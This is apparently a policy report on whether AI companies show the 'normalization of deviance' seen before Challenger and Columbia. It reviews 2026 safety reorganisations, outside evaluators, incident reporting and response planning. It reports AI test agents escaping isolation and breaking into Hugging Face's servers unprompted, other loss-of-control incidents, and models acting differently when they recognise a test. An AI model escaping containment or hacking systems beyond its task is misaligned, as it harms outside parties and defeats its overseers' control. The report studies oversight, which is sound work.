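Vaughan called what she found the "normalization of deviance". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* attributes it to production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. It starts when engineers see something the design does not allow, such as an eroded seal. They study it, decide it is tolerable this time and record their reasons. When the next flight comes back safely with similar damage, they treat that amount of damage as normal, which makes slightly worse damage easier to accept. Each decision looks reasonable compared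 with the previous one, so this can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking lives.

NASA came to accept foam strikes in the same way. Its requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam hit it so often that staff came to treat the damage as a repair job. A few days after the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam and doubted that it could have been the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

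According to the NASA history *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents. The chapter therefore does not independently confirm her theory, though the foam records were new evidence for it.

It can also be hard to tell this process from ordinary learning. Engineers cannot stop work for every oddity, and a safe flight is some evidence that an oddity is harmless, but it is a mistake to treat it as strong evidence. Before the Challenger disaster, shuttles had flown 24 times without the loss of a crew. By the rule of three, that record is still compatible with losing one flight in eight.

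### Does the pattern fit AI companies?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are drifting in the same way. It traces four mechanisms through earlier accidents and finds a parallel for each in AI development.

| Mechanism | Earlier accident | Claim about AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger: engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe | Competition puts the burden of proof on whoever argues for caution |
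| False assurance from past success | Challenger: each safe flight made the next easier to approve | Each release without a catastrophe lowers people's guard for the next |
| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island: warnings did not reach people who could act | Safety researchers' concerns may not affect release decisions |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing 737 MAX: the company's own staff did much of the regulator's safety analysis | Companies define, run and enforce their own tests |

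The last claim has the best support, since Anthropic sets and grades its own public goals. But "erosion" is an odd word for this, because AI companies have never had much independent oversight to lose.

The claim about false assurance is more doubtful. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its model had crossed a threshold, which suggests the company was not growing more comfortable. OpenAI also went against the pattern in August, when it decided to treat an unreleased model as possibly Critical.

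Barkett and colleagues chose their three accidents because they were well documented, and they accept that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often those mechanisms lead to disaster. Perrow's complaint about accident investigators applies here, because schedule pressure and divided departments are common. A fair test would also include companies that had both but no accident.

They also cite the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. The attack fits their theory if OpenAI's staff had seen earlier escapes and come to accept them. If staff had not noticed the earlier escapes, the company had a problem with detection, which more candid meetings would not have solved. Vaughan could trace the normalization of seal damage because NASA had recorded each case and the reasons for accepting it. An AI company could make the theory testable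 by keeping a similar dated log of odd behaviour, with the reason for accepting each case.

### OpenAI's changing safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff more often, and more publicly, than its main rivals. In 2023 it set up Superalignment, a team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. In May 2024 the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI closed it, saying that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, said that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The team had its own leaders but depended on the rest of the company for computing power, much as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money.

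In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that could match people at most work. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team that promoted the company's stated mission among its staff. Neither team was responsible for approving models, so disbanding them probably weakened OpenAI's release checks less than the headlines suggested.

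The Preparedness team was closer to those decisions, because it assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning (NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that all governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee whose leadership rotates every year (Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

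Early in 2026 OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness. In July it put research and safety under one vice-president, Mia Glaese. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which relies on reporting by Wired, dates the change to just after the release of GPT-5.6 and does not connect it with Hugging Face.

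The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. It said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the story and added OpenAI's denial a day later. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," said a spokesperson, who added that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

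Both sides describe much the same arrangement, with a senior person for each danger, but they disagree about whether those people still make up a team. It matters who assesses all the dangers together, because a model might seem tolerable on each one and still worry someone who considered them all. Constantin wrote that no single team now did this. OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does, but one executive with many duties may have less time for it than a dedicated team. The work was already spread across several teams in 2025, so the change in 2026 may have been smaller than either account suggests.

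### The case for integration

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July merger, saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Someone who helps plan the training can remove a fault while it is still easy to fix, whereas someone who sees only the finished model can do little but approve or delay it. Integration also shortens the path between the people who notice a problem and the people who can correct it, and Barkett and colleagues consider that path one of the usual weak points.

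The Columbia board worried instead about who has the last word. An invented example shows how the two concerns differ. Suppose a company has ten serious problems in a year. Safety staff inside the development teams notice eight in time, but managers act on only half of their reports. A separate body would notice only five, but could force action on 90% of those.

| Invented arrangement | Problems noticed | Share acted on | Problems dealt with |
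|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff inside the teams | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| Separate body | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Staff inside the teams, reporting to a separate body with power to act | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |

With these numbers, the first two arrangements work about equally well, and combining them works much better. The last row is optimistic, because colleagues may tell an inside safety engineer less if they know that her reports go to someone who can stop their project. The combination is still roughly the division that the Columbia board wanted, and it resembles Sandia's arrangement for its safety assessors.

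OpenAI has integrated the staff who notice problems without giving a separate body the power to act. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The leaders who can reject a recommendation also answer for revenue and release dates. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs give several senior managers a veto, which is an improvement on advice provided that they use it even when doing so loses the company money.

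Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to be able to delay or stop a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. They also want every formal safety objection to receive a written answer. Written answers would take little effort and would help with or without a separate safety body. If the company went ahead and the objection proved right, everyone could see who had dismissed it and why.

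### July 2026 and the pauses

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. They were looking for information that would help with the test task, and no person had told them to attack anyone. About 700 agents took part.

OpenAI afterwards stopped some of its work twice. *Path to Astra* describes the first stop, announced on 18 August, as a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September a model in training gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It had announced this pause by 25 September and resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from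 the internet, according to the news site The Insider. OpenAI has since introduced a central system for tracking and halting its models' work.

Anthropic had its own incidents during outside security tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its November delay, by contrast, applied to a training run that had not begun.

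| Pause | Length | Work affected |
|---|---|---|
| NASA after Columbia, 2003–05 | Nearly two and a half years | All shuttle flights |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Training of models for release |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Several weeks | Outside cyber tests and riskier training |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | About a week | Training of the most capable models |

The lengths of the pauses are not directly comparable, since NASA had lost seven people and had hardware to rebuild, while a software company can change its settings in an afternoon. The more telling difference is who decided when to restart. An outside group checked NASA's progress against a published list of 15 conditions, although NASA flew before meeting them all. OpenAI decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough. But both AI companies did stop valuable work, which counts against the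 view that commercial pressure always overrides safety concerns.

### Who must be told, and when

The Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to its technical report, OpenAI discovered its involvement on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It announced this the next day.

Legal reporting deadlines do not solve that problem, because they start when a developer discovers an incident. As passed in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. OpenAI would have met any of these deadlines in July. A short deadline may give a careless company a reason to avoid looking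 for incidents, unless the law also requires it to monitor its models.

California's act counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody, although a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. An agent that breaks into a company's systems and injures nobody might therefore fall outside the rule, even though such near misses are the cases an organisation most needs to study.

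On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found its models going beyond the intended limits of their tests. Both partners had been running cyber evaluations, some of which deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, so the testing itself had created some danger.

### Outside assessors

Before the breach, OpenAI largely controlled the terms on which outside evaluators worked. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. After the breach, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examined OpenAI's records. They had two days on site at first and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Because they had so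 much material to review, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's first agreement was with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, which makes Faculty an awkward choice for an independent judge.

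On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in a few defined categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The Reuters report *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, carried by NDTV, adds that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

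Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). The comparison is fair on access, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors, each of which has a separate task. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs.

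| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including what its monitors missed | One run only, a narrower scope than METR had proposed; a second assessment is not yet settled |
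| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of trained models are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

This falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read Slack, where staff message one another. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks her manager is hiding something is unlikely to accept those terms.

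OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo's publication terms are better than METR's were in June. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell its readers so.

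Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is a large omission, because the Columbia board learned much more that was new about what happened to NASA engineers' requests than about foam.

The dispute over three dismissals makes it harder to judge how freely staff will talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. They said the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). Korbak had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, and he said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said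 the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). Neither side has published enough to settle this. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may decide it is safer to say little to an assessor.

### California's lawsuit

Also on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that it failed to secure and monitor its tests, misled the public about their safety and became a public nuisance by endangering the community at large. He called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he also alleges that OpenAI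 ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack. Only ignoring the signs would be normalization of deviance.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It said it had worked extensively and transparently to understand and correct the behaviour, including through detailed technical and independent reports, and would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

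OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That figure is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders. If candid reports become evidence in court, other companies may keep fewer records, but a state can hardly ignore a break-in because the company responsible wrote a good report about it.

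Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each incident as one violation, 80 incidents would cost each defendant $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, and Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. His request that a judge order changes in how OpenAI works, reported in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), probably matters more. Such an order would let someone outside the company insist on a safeguard, a power that none of the four assessors has.

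### Before or after the incident

| Change | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI closes Superalignment | May 2024 | Before the breach |
| OpenAI spreads preparedness work across teams | By April 2025 | Before |
| OpenAI puts safety and research under one executive | July 2026 | Same month, with no reported link |
| OpenAI assigns preparedness work by subject | Late July 2026 | After |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | August and September 2026 | After |
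| Anthropic gives METR employee-level access | October 2026 | After |
| OpenAI admits four assessors | November 2026 | After |

Outside testing predates the incidents. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) already described independent assessment as critical, and METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it got desks in Anthropic's building. The incidents changed how much outsiders could see and how freely they could publish. Political pressure may also have contributed, since OpenAI linked its November agreements to the accord it signed at the White House in September.

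The earlier reorganisations may not have caused the breach. OpenAI might have lost control of its agents however it had organised its safety staff, and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during tests even though the company had not reorganised its safety staff in the same way. OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra and Anthropic's November delay were meant to prevent harm rather than respond to it.

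Changes made after an accident are also easier to reverse once people stop thinking about the accident. The Columbia board had "no confidence" that NASA could fly safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone, so it wanted a permanent authority with its own budget. OpenAI's agreements are pilots, and Apollo's four months end in spring 2027.

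## Which older practices AI developers can use, and on what conditions

Anthropic has compared its outside evaluators to bank examiners, and OpenAI has borrowed the safety case from older industries. Both assumed that a practice that worked against one hazard can work against another. AI policy researchers disagree about when that assumption is reasonable, and they have argued mostly about nuclear technology.

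### What researchers borrow from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. She searched academic databases and the web for articles and reports in English, then checked their reference lists for more. She included only works that were mainly about AI, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations.

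| Problem | What the works borrow | What they tend to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Handling a new technology early | Physicists' attempts at secrecy before 1945; the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy | Secrets leak, and rivals reject a plan that locks in one country's lead |
| Competition between states | Deterrence; control of key materials | Governments could control advanced chips as they control uranium, though chips are harder to detect |
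| International bodies and treaties | The International Atomic Energy Agency; arms-control inspections | Copying the agency whole would be a mistake, because software is harder to inspect |
| Safety rules within a country | Reactor licensing, accident liability, incident reports | Regulators can adapt proven methods |

Only the last row is mainly about how organisations run dangerous technology. Hatz describes the works in it as fairly new and rather optimistic. Some call for developers to prove that risks are below a limit set in advance, and one recommends that they decide beforehand which events they will report.

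Critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons object that a nuclear weapon is a narrow kind of device, whereas AI has uses across the economy. They add that private companies lead AI development and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz replies that much of the borrowing does not depend on close similarity. Nuclear strategy gives researchers a vocabulary for describing rivalry, even where the rivalry works differently. The history also provides warnings. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the atomic bomb project that developers should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping a secret lead. And because governments once seriously discussed international control of atomic energy, similar proposals for AI sound less absurd.

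Her reply is convincing for those three uses, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants to copy a working procedure, because a procedure depends on the details of the setting it came from. Hatz also relays the cautions that there has been only one nuclear age, that nobody can rerun it with different decisions, and that the surviving records may be biased. Another caution is that AI is changing so fast that the most relevant comparison may shift before researchers finish studying it. Her review covers works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so it cannot show how often researchers looked there and found nothing useful.

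### Are the old standards being weakened?

Khlaaf and Myers West worry instead that AI companies use the language of nuclear safety without adopting its standards. In the older industries, somebody first decides how much risk is tolerable, and engineers then have to show that the system stays within that limit. Many industries express the requirement as a safety integrity level, which limits how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. The lowest level allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and the highest allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing by testing alone that a system meets even the one-in-10,000 limit would take 30,000 trials without a failure.

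Khlaaf and Myers West object that the companies' frameworks promise that models will not cause a large-scale catastrophe without giving a figure for how unlikely that must be. They also object that Google DeepMind uses a safety case to set a target, when a safety case is supposed to argue that a system meets a target already set. They reject competition with China as an excuse, because it was during a real arms race that Chauncey Starr, who had helped develop the Hiroshima bomb, proposed the risk limits they use as their model.

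They are right about the missing numbers, but numbers can be as meaningless as promises. Stevens found that contractors claimed failure rates that no data could support. Their argument is weaker when they ask engineers to test a system for one specific use, as aviation regulators do when they certify a type of aircraft. That suits a targeting system better than a general model with millions of users. In 2025 they also treated models acting on their own as speculative, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against that.

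Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI is less novel than its developers think. They say that in disasters such as Challenger and Bhopal, people knew of the hazard beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting on it. Exercise Cygnus fits this pattern well. If the pattern is the usual one, AI developers can learn a good deal from older organisations even though the machines are different.

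Kroll and colleagues also give an example of careless borrowing. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. The version in the MAX differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. A management practice can fail in the same way if a company copies it without checking what made it work.

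### Four differences that matter

The weapons laboratories could spend five years studying plutonium because the warheads would still be in service when they finished. AI models change within months, so a developer would have replaced a model long before a five-year study of it ended.

Developers also know of no law, comparable to those of physics, that they could use to predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. A weapon designer can check a calculation against an explosion recorded decades ago because plutonium still obeys the same laws.

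A model may also adapt to the safeguard, which a flood cannot do. Some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, whereas a reactor behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present. The closest older parallel is military, since a Soviet commander could have changed his targets after seeing how the US Army had spread out its battle groups.

Finally, competing companies build AI models. Los Alamos and Livermore were rivals, but one government paid for both and could order each to examine the other's work. An AI company that shows its methods to a rival may lose customers. Hatz reviewed a study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust because it can reveal sensitive information.

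These differences affect what developers can learn about a model much more than what they can learn about their own organisation. A company can find out this week whether its night staff have the authority to stop a training run and whether anyone at its cloud provider would answer the phone.

### Planning for safeguards to fail

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that developers' frameworks are almost entirely about prevention. He accepts that prevention still matters most for risks to human survival. But even prevention that works 99% of the time will sometimes fail, and he argues that extra effort now achieves the most if it goes into preparing a joint response, which few people have worked on.

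Mengesha supports this with reasoning and comparisons, but does not measure what either kind of effort achieves. His best evidence comes from experimental games about climate change. When players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, they stopped investing enough to avoid it, even though they all preferred to cooperate. He expects AI developers to hold back similarly, because none of them knows what the others would do. He also thinks companies underinvest in resilience because they pay for it themselves while everyone benefits.

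*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, suggests that firms and countries have a selfish reason to invest in limiting their losses from AI accidents, because those that lose less could overtake others that adopted AI earlier. A company that can keep working when its AI system is down gets most of the benefit itself. But a response plan shared with competitors also benefits them, so companies will probably be slower to pay for one.

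Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, such as a model that has copied itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would make them act, what they would do, and what money and staff they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans to look for gaps. If a developer found such a copy running on rented computers, its duty officer would open the plan and call the cloud company, which would already have stated when it would cut off a customer. The agency on call would know what both intended to do.

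Nobody has run such a registry for AI, so the evidence comes from other emergencies. Exercise Cygnus showed that hospitals planned to send patients to a social care system without room for them, and comparing the plans on paper might have shown the same. The British policy institute Chatham House describes a similar need during WannaCry, a ransomware attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day in 2017. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. Chatham House concludes from this attack, the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 that a response goes best when institutions and technical expertise exist before the crisis.

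COVID-19 also shows that having an institution is not enough to ensure a coordinated response. Mengesha cites the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report certain outbreaks quickly, as a model of coordination agreed in advance. They were in force in 2020, but Chatham House describes the global response as improvised, partly because the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers. Mengesha acknowledges that countries have been slow to implement the regulations. He also warns that companies might file plans they could not carry out, which would make the registry a collection of fantasy documents. He suggests that companies post a bond and lose it if they fail to act when their own conditions are met. A simpler check would be to call the phone numbers in the plans without warning.

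### The four phases in China

Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases, and officials have used them for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each phase could mean for AI.

| Phase | What the developer would do | Who else would act |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Set capability thresholds and the safeguards for each; share news of threats with other developers | Government opens a channel for incident reports |
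| Warn | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious requests from users | Computing providers look for rogue copies |
| Respond | Restrict or withdraw the model, fix the fault and report it | Computing providers cut off hardware; outside experts help |
| Recover | Investigate without blaming individuals, revise the rules, rehearse past incidents | Agencies and computing providers join the rehearsals |

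Zhang and colleagues say that frontier safety frameworks mainly cover the first two rows of the table. They compare their focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A developer that adopted only a framework would therefore know when to add safeguards, but might have no plan if they failed.

There is modest evidence for the response phase. Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people in February 2024 after it produced faulty ones, which shows that a company can withdraw a feature quickly when it controls the servers. A company would find it much harder to withdraw a model after someone had stolen its weights. Zhang and colleagues do not test how well the four phases worked in earlier Chinese emergencies. They report that eight of the 20 companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, including all three Chinese signatories, had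 not done so.

It is also unclear who in the Chinese government would take charge. According to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's article *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and some lack the technical skill to judge a frontier model. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot require companies to give them access.

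In October 2026, American agencies released ten similar voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Staff would watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notify the government.

Recent experience suggests that developers most need to improve at noticing incidents and notifying those affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. OpenAI has admitted that it should have been much faster. Preparing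 a list of government contacts in advance would have taken almost no effort.

### When there is no recovery

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that although response plans are useless once it is impossible to regain control of an AI system, preparation can move some cases from "impossible" to "extremely costly". For example, if power stations have shutdown controls that only a person on site can operate, an escaped system cannot keep its electricity on by hacking. He also wants stronger food, medicine and power supplies, because leaders who expect a shutdown to kill many people may hesitate to order one.

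Gruetzemacher would handle accidents and hostile systems differently. In an accident where several AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit-breakers would stop them, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. The developer and the infrastructure operators would set the trigger beforehand, so nobody would have to make a decision during the accident. Against a system that deliberately resisted control, officials would step up the response from closer monitoring to cutting off networks and, in the worst case, electricity. They would have to remove the threat before restoring service, because otherwise it would start again.

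The logic is sound, but nobody knows how many outcomes such measures would change. The circuit-breakers have good precedents in markets and reactors, but the measures against a hostile system have none and depend on engineers finding every route that a very capable opponent might use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that success in a local incident or a recovery exercise is weak evidence of success in a civilisation-scale disaster, where the resources needed for recovery might not survive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested".

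An invented example shows how the objection affects Mengesha's claim. Suppose safeguards fail seriously 20 times in 1,000 years, and responders contain 20% of the failures that can be contained. A developer can spend its next million dollars either on prevention, which would cut failures by 10%, or on response, which would raise that 20% to 40%.

| Failures that allow no recovery | Uncontained failures in 1,000 years, now | After spending on prevention | After spending on response |
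|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 14.4 | 12 |
| Half | 18 | 16.2 | 16 |
| Three-quarters | 19 | 17.1 | 18 |

In this example, spending on response is better until about 55% of failures allow no recovery, after which spending on prevention is better. The exact threshold applies only to the example, but the case for prevention generally grows as more failures allow no recovery. People who expect most AI catastrophes to allow no recovery should therefore put their next dollar into prevention, while people who expect many smaller ones have good reason to agree with Mengesha. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the second view at least in part, since it expects frontier AI to cause some incidents even with safeguards in place.

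### Five practices and their conditions

The judgements in the rest of this section are this report's own, and describe the position at the end of November 2026.

Peer review between rivals worked at the weapons laboratories because each had the skill to find the other's mistakes and the government gave each access to the other's work. METR's staff at Anthropic have much of that access, but they do not build frontier models. A government could get closer to the laboratories' arrangement by paying engineers from one developer to review another's containment under a secrecy agreement. Containment is a better subject for review than training methods because a company gives away less by revealing how it isolates a model than by revealing how it makes one.

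A stated margin needs a measurable quantity and a known point of failure. Developers have neither for a model's willingness to deceive, but they could state a margin for some safeguards. Suppose a company decides that its monitors may miss at most 1% of escape attempts. It stages 3,000 attempts, and the monitors miss nine, or 0.3%. The margin is 0.7 percentage points, a comfortable 3.5 times the sampling uncertainty of about 0.2 points. But if models try to escape more cleverly when they do not think they are being tested, the true uncertainty is larger by an unknown amount. The company should publish that warning with the ratio.

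Function-based procedures probably suit AI best, because they were designed for operators who do not know what has gone wrong. A developer's version could check four things: whether staff can stop every running copy of the model, whether they know where all copies of the weights are, whether the model is confined to its permitted area, and whether the activity logs are complete. If any check failed, staff would restore that function before investigating the cause. OpenAI's central system for halting its models is a start on the first check. The procedure fails if the instruments fail, and the Australian breach went unnoticed for about two months.

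Near-miss reporting works when people can report small events without punishment and someone competent investigates them. There has been some progress in AI. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model, unable to load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The White House's AI task force has since said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but according to Delo, the task force is not a regulator and no federal law requires such reports.

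State and foreign rules leave gaps too. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Australia's government has agreed to consider mandatory incident reporting with deadlines, and it plans to create a new AI safety regulator (UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*).

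A trial unit is useful when it does the organisation's real work for long enough to reveal faults, while everyone else keeps the old arrangement. Developers already try new models on a few employees. They could also try a reorganisation on one product team, by moving its safety staff and comparing the team with another for six months. None of the reorganisations at OpenAI described earlier is known to have started that way. Such a trial would be cheap, and a change of models halfway through would matter little because the company would be testing whether managers act on warnings.

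| Practice | Condition that made it work | Do AI developers meet it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Rival peer review | Equally skilled rivals with access to each other's work and a common paymaster | Mostly no. Some outside evaluators have good access, but rival developers do not |
| Stated margins | A measurable quantity, a known failure point and records of full tests | No for dangerous abilities; possible for some monitors and barriers |
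| Function-based procedures | A short list of vital functions, reliable instruments and staff with authority to act | Partly. Companies can halt models but have noticed some escapes late |
| Near-miss reporting | Protection for people who report, and independent investigation | Partly. Companies disclose some incidents, but the rules have gaps and staff may fear dismissal |
| Trial units before general change | Realistic work, enough time and outside assessment | Partly for new models; no known case for reorganised safety teams |
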